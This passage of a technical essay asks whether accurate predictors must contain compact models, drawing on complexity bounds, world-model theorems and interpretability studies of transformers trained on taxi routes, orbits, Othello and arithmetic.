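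These networks are a favourable case for premise 2, the step from low true error to a short description. Their training accuracy stays perfect while their held-out accuracy rises and their description gets shorter, and the mechanism is known for addition. But the tasks have fewer than 13,000 possible inputs, the researchers knew the rule in advance, and most of the networks needed regularization, which itself favours simpler solutions. The Pythia language models, which became harder to compress during training, had to learn far more than one rule.

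Even on a small task, a network can have perfect accuracy at different levels of complexity. In one task that Liu and colleagues studied, the network compares two five-digit binary numbers and marks each position where the digits differ. After the network had generalized, its number of linear rules rose from about 15 to 20 and then fell again. They suspect that it switched between treating the digit pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) as one case, which gives three cases for each of the five positions, and treating them separately, which gives four.

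## What a short description shows about mechanism

The networks that learned modular addition became easier to compress as they generalized, and Nanda and colleagues found the circuit responsible inside one of them. Premises 2 to 4 make similar connections for any accurate predictor: low error implies a short description, a short description rules out a lookup table, and anything that is not a table contains a model. If we read these premises as claims about one given program, only premise 3 has a proof, and that proof depends on what counts as a table.

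### Accuracy sets a minimum length

Suppose a target rule f gives a label of 0 or 1 to each of N inputs, and a program h agrees with f except on a share ε of them. Anyone who has h can turn it into f by adding a list of the inputs on which to reverse its answer. That list takes at most about N · H(ε) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the binary entropy of ε. If K stands for the length of the shortest program that computes a function, then K(f) can't exceed K(h) by more than the length of the list. Apart from a small extra term,

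K(h) ≥ K(f) − N · H(ε).

A program's accuracy therefore sets a *lower* limit on its length. If coin flips chose the labels of 10,000 inputs, K(f) is about 10,000 bits, and a program that gets 90 per cent of them right needs at least about 5,310 bits. For parity on all 1,048,576 strings, an error of 1 per cent makes N · H(ε) about 84,700 bits, far more than the 500 bits of Program A, so the formula gives no limit.

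A program's behaviour can't set an upper limit on its length, because code that never runs (*dead code*) makes a program longer without changing its answers. If we add a million unread bits to Program A, it still makes no errors but becomes about as long as the complete parity table. We could try to delete the dead code before measuring the length, but no general method finds all of it. A line after a loop may be dead only if the loop never ends, and no program can decide that for every loop.

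A defender of premise 2 can measure the function instead of the program, so that padding makes no difference. But the complete parity table and Program A compute the same function, so this measure is the same for both. Premise 3 therefore has to be about the length of the program itself, which success does not limit.

To conclude that a particular program is short, we have to measure it or know something about how it came about. Assuming that programs arise from coin flips, with probability 2^−L for a program of L bits, isn't enough. Each unread bit halves the probability of a particular program but doubles the number of ways to fill the padding, so the two effects cancel. Padding lowers the total probability only because its length has to be specified, which takes about 20 bits for 1,000 unread ones.

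### Ruling out a table by its length

Harwood's test in *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* takes the program's length as given. A table must hold an entry for every input-output pair it gets right, so a program shorter than the smallest such table is not a table. If all N inputs and all N outputs are different, the table has 2N distinct entries. Each needs log₂(2N) bits, for a total of

2N log₂(2N) bits.

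Suppose a 10,000-bit program appears to add 1,000 zeros to the end of any string. A table of 501 pairs takes 9,989 bits and would fit inside the program, but a table of 502 pairs takes 10,011 bits and would not. So 502 correct answers rule out a table. Harwood recommends testing inputs with varied outputs, because these take the most bits to store. Parity has only two outputs, which take about two bits each, but Program A is only 500 bits long, so it needs about 57 correct answers to pass the test.

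Harwood calls the result a very weak selection theorem because it uses an assumption about the program's structure (its length), together with the program's behaviour, to draw a further conclusion about its structure. Commenters on the post proposed several programs that get around the result.

Some tables return a default output for inputs they have not stored, whereas Harwood had assumed that a table would return an error message, or at least a wrong answer. A table like Program B gets every string labelled 0 right without storing it. If the labels are evenly split, it needs rows for only half of the strings tested, and those rows can leave out the label. It therefore takes about 160 correct answers, instead of 57, to rule out that a 500-bit program is such a table.

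Hashing removes the inputs from the table. A hash function is a fixed rule that turns any input into a row number, and the program returns the output in that row. The commenter who raised this suggested counting distinct outputs instead of pairs, and Harwood agreed that this is the right count for excluding lookup at every stage of a program. By the same formula, N different outputs take N log₂ N bits, so the 10,000-bit program must now get 1,003 different answers right. This count is useless for parity, because a program can always end by looking up one of two outputs.

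Another commenter asked about programs that compute a remainder and then look it up. Harwood classifies them by whether the first step is one-to-one. A program that reverses the order of the bits and then searches 1,048,576 rows is still a table, because each row belongs to one string. Counting the ones and looking up the count in 21 rows doesn't make a program a table, because many strings share a row. Some programs fall in between, such as one that treats each string and its mirror image as the same input. It needs 524,800 rows, which make up nearly all of its length, but it also uses a fact about parity, that reversing a string doesn't change the number of ones.

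Harwood's test is therefore sound for the tables it defines. In these examples, allowing defaults nearly triples the number of correct answers the test requires, and allowing hashing doubles that number. For parity with hashing, no number of correct answers is enough. The test also does not rule out a program that contains a large table as one of its parts.

### Short programs without a model

Premise 4 requires the predictor to have no lookup table and to compute its outputs with parts that represent the process behind the data. Some short programs lack such parts, or have them only some of the time.

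A program could compute the parity of every 20-bit string in advance, store all 1,048,576 answers in memory, erase the routine that produced them, and then answer by lookup. Its code might take 600 bits, so it would easily pass Harwood's test, but while answering questions it works exactly like the complete table. If a fault flips one stored bit, one answer changes, whereas a fault in Program A's counter would affect a huge number of answers. The same caution applies to the requential codes of Qiu and colleagues, which describe how to regenerate a network, not how the finished network computes.

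A program can be short but slow, as brute-force search shows. A program of a few hundred bits can find the smallest factor of any whole number above 1 by trying 2, 3, 4 and so on. It is always right, but for the product of two 100-digit primes it needs around 10^99 divisions or more. One of Harwood's commenters described this type of program, which can check an answer but can find one only by trying them all. It encodes the definition of a factor and nothing else about how factors behave. A table of the answers would be fast but impossibly long. *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning* (2026) uses separate limits in its account of how people learn sequences, one on the description length of the program a person retains and another on the computation spent searching for it.

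A short rule can also predict well without representing any causes. "It will rain tomorrow if the barometer fell today" takes very few bits to describe and may do well on held-out days. But the barometer doesn't cause the rain, and if someone lowers the reading by hand, the rule will predict rain even when none is coming. Held-out data can't reveal this problem, because nobody tampered with the barometer on those days either.

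A predictor may have to represent causes to perform well when conditions change. Richens and Everitt, in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved this for agents with low *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable performance. An agent that keeps its regret low across a large set of changes to the data distribution must have learned an approximate causal model of the process that generates the data, or an exact one if the agent is optimal.

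Finally, a program may consist of many small rules of thumb. Forty weather rules of 50 bits each, such as "west wind and falling pressure mean rain", take 2,000 bits. If they fit 10,000 examples, the Occam bound limits their true error to 13.9 per cent, the same limit as for any other program of that length that fits them. Each rule captures a regularity in the data, but no part of the program has to represent a storm moving across a map. If we call the whole collection a model, premise 4 is almost true by definition and we learn little from it about mechanism.

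Conversely, a weather simulator may take many millions of bits to describe and hours to run, even though its parts represent air, water and heat. A program's length, speed and resemblance to the world can therefore vary separately, so measuring one does not measure the others.

### A model as shared information

Several recent theorems show that successful behaviour implies a "model", without mentioning lookup tables. They improve on the good regulator theorem, whose "model" is only a mapping from states to actions, but their definitions of "model" differ.

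In *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025), Ruffini treats a world W and a regulator R as two deterministic programs that exchange outputs for a fixed number of steps. The regulator is good if it makes the world's output easier to compress. If the output's shortest description takes b bits with the regulator off and a bits with it on, the gap is Δ = b − a.

Ruffini defines a model as shared algorithmic information,

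M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W, R),

where K(W, R) is the length of the shortest description of both programs together. M is the number of bits we save by describing the two together instead of separately, and the regulator contains a model of the world if M is greater than zero. For example, Ruffini credits a simple on/off thermostat with a very compressed model, because its rule reflects the facts that heating raises the temperature and that rooms warm up slowly. Control theory has a stricter standard for perfect regulation, the internal model principle, which requires a working copy of whatever generates the disturbances. The simple thermostat doesn't have one.

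The main theorem assumes that programs have probability 2^−L, as if from coin flips. Given the regulated output, the probability of any *particular* pair of world and regulator is at most

C · 2^M · 2^−Δ,

where C is a constant. Each bit by which M falls short of Δ halves this limit. Ruffini concludes that M is very unlikely to be much smaller than Δ.

That conclusion is doubtful, because the theorem limits the probability of each pair but not their combined probability. Suppose a machine prints a million random bits unless someone holds down a switch, in which case it prints zeros. A regulator that holds down the switch creates a gap of almost a million bits, but M can't exceed the regulator's length, which might be only 50 bits. Any one such machine is extremely improbable, as the theorem requires. However, there are 2^1,000,000 of them, one for each string they could print, and together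 they are far more probable than Ruffini's conclusion allows.

The regulator may also make no use of the information it shares with the world. If we paste the world's entire program into the regulator as dead code, M reaches its maximum but the regulator's behaviour doesn't change. Ruffini says explicitly that the regulator need not contain a copy of the world's dynamics or a separate planner. It only behaves *as if* it were minimising the complexity of the output.

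### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use a definition closer to the everyday meaning. Their world model is a set of estimates of the probability that each action, taken in each state, leads to each possible next state. They assume the environment has finitely many states, fixed probabilities and at least two actions, and that every state can be reached from every other. The agent sees the full state, acts deterministically and can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps in sequence, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

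Their proof works by offering the agent a choice. Suppose we want to know how often a push opens a stiff door. We tell the agent to push it 500 times. With its first action, the agent chooses whether success means that the door opens at most k times or more than k times. A competent agent picks the more probable outcome, so as we raise k from 0 to 500, its choice switches near the expected number of openings. If it switches at about 150, the probability that a push opens the door is about 30 per cent.

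For a true probability P, the error of this estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The 500 pushes take 1,001 steps. Each push takes two steps, one to reach the door and push it and one to get the required result, and the first action adds one more. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within 2.2 percentage points of the truth.

Richens and colleagues also tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered probabilities became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals, even though the agent always failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. They proved that the choices of agents whose goals concern only the next state may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

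Unlike dead code, the recovered information must affect what the agent does, because the procedure's only evidence is the agent's actions. But the theorem does not show that the agent plans with a model. An environment of this size has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, each with 501 values of k, which makes about a million either-or goals. An agent could store its first action for each goal in a table of a million bits, along with directions for reaching each state. The procedure would recover the same probabilities from this table as from an agent that calculates. If the agent is optimal, its choices switch only once for each combination, so a list of 2,000 switching points, at about 9 bits each, could replace the million entries. That list is a set of estimated probabilities, but the agent reads it only to choose its first action. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that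 they prove that a world model exists in the agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions), not that the agent uses it for anything in particular, such as planning.

Even a perfect model in this sense may not determine what causes what. If a state consists of two quantities that change together, the probabilities of the next state generally don't show whether one affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one.

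*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and don't see the full state. For random agents, the theorem requires δ to be below one half. The paper also proves a version that needs far fewer goals, each with only two alternatives.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the original requirement is unrealistic. They prove that a suboptimal agent that considers only its current state can't maintain any fixed failure rate below 100 per cent on goals of every length. They therefore certify one transition at a time, using only goals whose best possible success rate depends on that transition. With 100 repetitions, a failure rate of 1 per cent and a true probability of 30 per cent, their error bound is about 0.7 percentage points. Their procedure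 checks the agent's choices against the true probability, so whoever runs it must already know that probability. Outside the certified transitions, any model that fits the agent's choices must differ from the real environment, so it may describe only the agent's behaviour.

An agent with a single goal reveals much less. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) considers agents that maximise one reward and choose each action from the current state alone. With n states and m actions, and all environments equally likely beforehand, learning the optimal policy provides exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment, or about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions. Writing the policy as a table with one action per state takes the same number of bits, so every bit of the table carries information about the environment.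 Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form a model inside the agent would take.

### What an agent has to remember

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) comes closest to a result about internal structure. The agent may act at random and see only part of the environment's state. It needs low regret only on average over a set of bets about what it will observe after a given series of actions, so it can do badly on some bets. The bets must include enough cases where one outcome is clearly more likely than the other, since otherwise an agent could do well by always betting the same way. A "predictive world model" here is any internal mechanism sufficient to determine or approximate the probabilities of those observations.

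Nayebi first shows that low regret limits how often an agent bets on the less likely outcome. If an outcome has a probability of 90 per cent and the agent's regret on such bets averages 1 per cent, it can bet against the outcome at most 1.1 per cent of the time. But even perfect betting may not reveal the probabilities, because the best bet is the same whether an outcome has a probability of 60 or 90 per cent. A classifier's held-out accuracy has the same limitation, since the best answer depends only on which label is more likely.

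Nayebi recovers the probabilities by letting the agent choose between betting on the outcome and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. The odds at which the agent switches between the two show the probability it acts on. With 50 different lotteries and an average regret of 0.1 per cent, the typical error in the recovered probabilities is at most about 4.6 percentage points.

Another of Nayebi's theorems, about memory, assumes that the past can influence the agent's bets only through an internal memory state. Suppose the agent is looking at a closed box. In one history, it saw someone put a ball inside, and the probability of finding a ball is 90 per cent. In the other, it saw someone take the ball out, and the probability is 10 per cent. If both histories leave the same memory, the agent must bet the same way in both. It then wins half the time on average across the two histories,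 whereas the best agent wins 90 per cent of the time, so its regret is 44 per cent. An agent with low regret must therefore remember which of the two events it saw.

This result shows that the agent uses what it retains, because the difference in memory changes the bet. The assumption about memory makes this possible, much as the bottleneck does in Wentworth's version of the good regulator theorem. But the result doesn't specify what form the memory takes. An agent could record everything it has observed and look up each bet in an enormous table of histories, and its memory would keep all the distinctions that the result requires.

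What an agent must remember also depends on the bets. Nayebi notes that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must distinguish between internal states that its goals never test. If none of the bets concerns the box, the agent can forget the ball and still have no regret.

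## Testing trained networks for compact mechanisms

A network can predict well without tracking the state of its environment if its task rarely depends on that state. In one game, players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the grid is full. A program that ignores the grid and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, because a move is illegal only if the column is full. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, used this game to show that correct next steps can be weak evidence that a network tracks the state. Researchers have therefore tested networks on altered tasks, and have examined and changed their internal states.

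### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on taxi journeys through Manhattan, which they represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each journey gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns, such as "north, north-west, east", but no map. One network was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random journeys. On held-out journeys, almost every turn the networks predicted was legal, and the shortest-route network found the shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

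If a network tracks the taxi's position, it should allow the same continuations after any two routes that reach the same intersection with the same destination. On this test, where 1 is perfect, the three networks scored 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50. Another test forced detours by giving each turn a 10 per cent chance of being swapped for the legal turn the network rated least likely. The shortest-route network's share of valid journeys fell from 99 to 6 per cent. The random-journey network did much better, but its share fell to 51 per cent when the chance of a swap was 75 per cent.

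Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-journey network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's internal map was incoherent.

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map in the random-journey network's internal states. They averaged the states for each intersection, then matched new states to the nearest average. This identified the taxi's position at least 90 per cent of the time for 99.6 per cent of intersections. To test whether the network uses this information, they subtracted the pattern for the taxi's current intersection and added the pattern for another one near the destination. In 93 per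 cent of 200 cases, the network then chose the correct turn for the new position. It did so in 8 per cent of cases when they used patterns from random intersections, and never when they left the states unchanged.

Beckmann and colleagues traced the errors to the network losing its place on this map. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns. The correct pattern weakens, and a wrong one can take over, late in a long journey that is still far from its destination, a situation that hardly ever occurs in the training data. Strengthening the correct pattern after every turn raised the share of journeys without an illegal turn from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success with detours from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. The comparison with random errors could not rule out this explanation, because these errors cluster in unusual situations.

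The two networks trained on shortest routes had no comparable map. Only 12.7 per cent of intersections in one and 17.1 per cent in the other passed the same 90 per cent threshold, and the networks almost never completed a journey with detours. Networks with and without an internal map therefore both had nearly perfect next-turn accuracy, and the training data seem to explain most of the difference between them.

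### Adapting to new tasks

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network could reuse what it had learned. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary orbits, each from a different solar system. It predicted the planets' positions in new systems almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then trained it further on examples labelled with the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun and r is the distance between them.

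A program that searches for formulas then fitted a law to the network's force predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It found a different, nonsensical law each time. One law made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law from a predictor that had received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the search method was not the problem.

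The network's input format may have been part of the problem. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) point out that the network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 intervals, and that neighbouring intervals began with unrelated codes. They trained new transformers on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could see. When a transformer could see two positions, a linear formula recovered the force from its internal states almost exactly (R² about 0.999). When it could see 100, a linear formula recovered the force less well (about 0.9) but the shape of the elliptical orbit almost exactly (about 0.998).

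The networks given 100 positions also made more accurate predictions, so choosing by test score would favour networks that represent ellipses over those that represent forces. An ellipse takes only a few numbers to specify, and it predicts the rest of an orbit that was not in the training data, although Liu and colleagues compare the ellipse method to memorizing the training distribution. A network can therefore fail a test for Newton's law and still contain a compact model of something else. The linear formulas show only that these quantities are present in the network, not that it uses them.

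The evidence from the board game Othello is also mixed. In 2023, researchers trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves without showing it the board or the rules. It still performed well when they removed large parts of the tree of possible games from its training data. According to *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026), this rules out simple recall. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises later studies, which found that the network first updates an internal representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found representations of the board in seven language models trained on the game.

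Vafa and colleagues gave Othello networks new tasks by assigning each board a random label and training the networks on a few examples. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two games that lead to the same board and distinguish games that lead to different ones. A transformer already trained on Othello games scored 0.70 and 0.62 on these two measures, where 1 is perfect. A transformer without that training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so prior training had not made the network more likely to use the board in new tasks.

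The networks tended to treat boards with the same legal moves alike. Beckmann and colleagues found similar grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns have similar patterns. The taxi network also has a detailed map, so the grouping doesn't show that a map is missing. The grouping even helps, because when the network mistakes one intersection for another, a turn that is legal at one is often legal at the other.

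### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) asked whether language models do arithmetic with an algorithm or from memory. They gave four models problems such as 226 − 68. To find the parts that matter, they replaced the activity of one part at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured the effect on the answer. These parts accounted for 96 per cent of performance by their measure. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough.

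Most of these neurons follow narrow rules. One responds when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders or digit patterns. Suppose one rule favours numbers from 150 to 180, another favours even numbers, and a third favours numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit all three, and another range rule could single out 158, the correct answer.

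Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of rule. Switching off all the neurons matched to one type of rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and affected other problems less. They acknowledge that they chose the types by looking for patterns people can recognise, so the models may divide up the task differently.

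They called this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". Each rule covers many problems, so the mechanism is not a lookup table, but no single rule carries out the whole calculation. Its length may also fall between that of a table and that of a short program. There are 500,500 ordered pairs of whole numbers with a sum below 1,000, so a table of their sums takes about 5 million bits at 10 bits per answer. If each of the 3,200 neurons' rules took 100 bits to state, the collection would take 320,000 bits, whereas a short program for addition might take 500. Like the program made of forty weather rules, such a collection satisfies premise 4 only if any set of useful rules counts as a model, so it is not clearly either a table or a model.

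In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found a more unified mechanism in three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also studied. These models represent a number by its position on a line and on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They add by combining rotations, much like the small networks that learned modular addition. Replacing the internal state for one number with a version rebuilt from the line and circles restored most of the information needed for addition. On three other tasks, including whole-number division, the rebuilt version did worse than a general-purpose summary of the same size.

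The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, since a neuron that responds to even answers could be detecting a position on the circle that repeats every two numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports separate circuits for different digit positions. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still considers a unified account an open question.

In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) found that Llama-3 models use a shared set of neurons for arithmetic presented as symbols, word problems and computer code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, copying these neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions. But the successful run had already reached the answer, so the copied activity may have carried the answer. The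 result is therefore better evidence of a shared representation of answers than of a shared method.

### Telling one model from many rules

A network that adds numbers below 1,000 correctly on held-out problems may be using one general procedure or many narrow rules. To help tell which, we could change the distribution by using longer numbers or new symbols, since rules tied to particular ranges should then fail. *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) cites models that add well in the usual notation but do badly with unfamiliar symbols, or give different answers for a + b and b + a. Success on such a test is more informative than failure, because a network with a good model may fail to apply it, as the taxi network did when it lost track of its position.

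Researchers could train the network on only a few examples of a new task, such as saying which of two sums is larger. A network that already represents each sum as a single quantity should learn this quickly. If it doesn't, the cause may be the further training or the format of the data.

The most direct test is to change an internal state. If we replace the network's representation of 226 with that of 227, a general procedure should increase every sum that uses the number by exactly one. Switching off a narrow rule should mainly affect the problems it covers, as Nikankin and colleagues found. But a failed edit may mean only that the researcher changed the wrong state. In the taxi network, editing the position with averaged patterns worked in 93 per cent of cases, while patterns taken from trained classifiers worked in at most 59 per cent.

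### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

If we understand how a network works, we should be able to prove that it works without trying every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using 151 small transformers that find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of the 16,777,216 (64⁴) possible inputs.

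The network first gives each number a weight that grows by a factor of about 3.4 for every increase of one, then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights. Their order has little effect. Even for 50, 49, 49 and 49, the largest number gets about 53 per cent of the weight.

Gross and colleagues used this knowledge in computer-assisted proofs of a minimum accuracy:

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy (average) | Calculations | Unexplained quantities |
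|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.92% | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Also group smaller numbers and assume the worst case | 70.2% | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

The 95.3 per cent proof uses the network's structure to show that if the network is right on certain inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the inputs that mix them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the range of numbers instead of the fourth power. The 70.2 per cent proof also uses the fact that larger numbers get more weight, so it can treat all sufficiently small numbers together.

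The last column roughly counts the quantities a proof must take from the network because the explanation doesn't supply them. A short proof with a high guarantee therefore indicates a good explanation. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees were generally higher for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

The guarantees weaken because no real network matches its explanation exactly. The proof has to allow for the small deviations combining in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts separately, these worst-case errors grew so large that the guarantee became worthless.

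A statistical bound needs a random sample and can fail with probability δ, but it requires no knowledge of the mechanism. A compact proof holds with certainty for the particular network without a sample, but somebody must first identify the mechanism and define the correct answer for every input. That is easy when the task is to find the largest of four numbers, but nobody can do it for ordinary language. Even on the four-number task, a test-set bound can certify higher accuracy than the proof. If one of these networks made eight mistakes on 10,000 random inputs, the test-set bound would limit its error to 1.3 per cent at δ = 0.05, compared with 4.7 per cent from the better of the two shorter proofs.

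Compact proofs are more useful for comparing explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Earlier researchers had proposed two conflicting mechanisms, and Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee from either. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks, and checking it was three times faster than trying every input.

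So far, people have had to design such proofs by hand for each network and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) describes how to build them from a crosscoder, an auxiliary network that breaks another network's activity across many layers into a shared set of features. For a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories, the resulting bound was non-vacuous within a single layer of one type but vacuous for the whole model. One reason is that several features usually affect the same neuron, and the proof has to account for their interactions.

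Another approach estimates a network's average performance from its weights. It doesn't assume the worst case, so the estimate isn't guaranteed to be correct. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) reports such a method, which needs far less computation than testing random inputs. So far it works for wide networks with random weights, which haven't been trained and so have no learned mechanism to explain.
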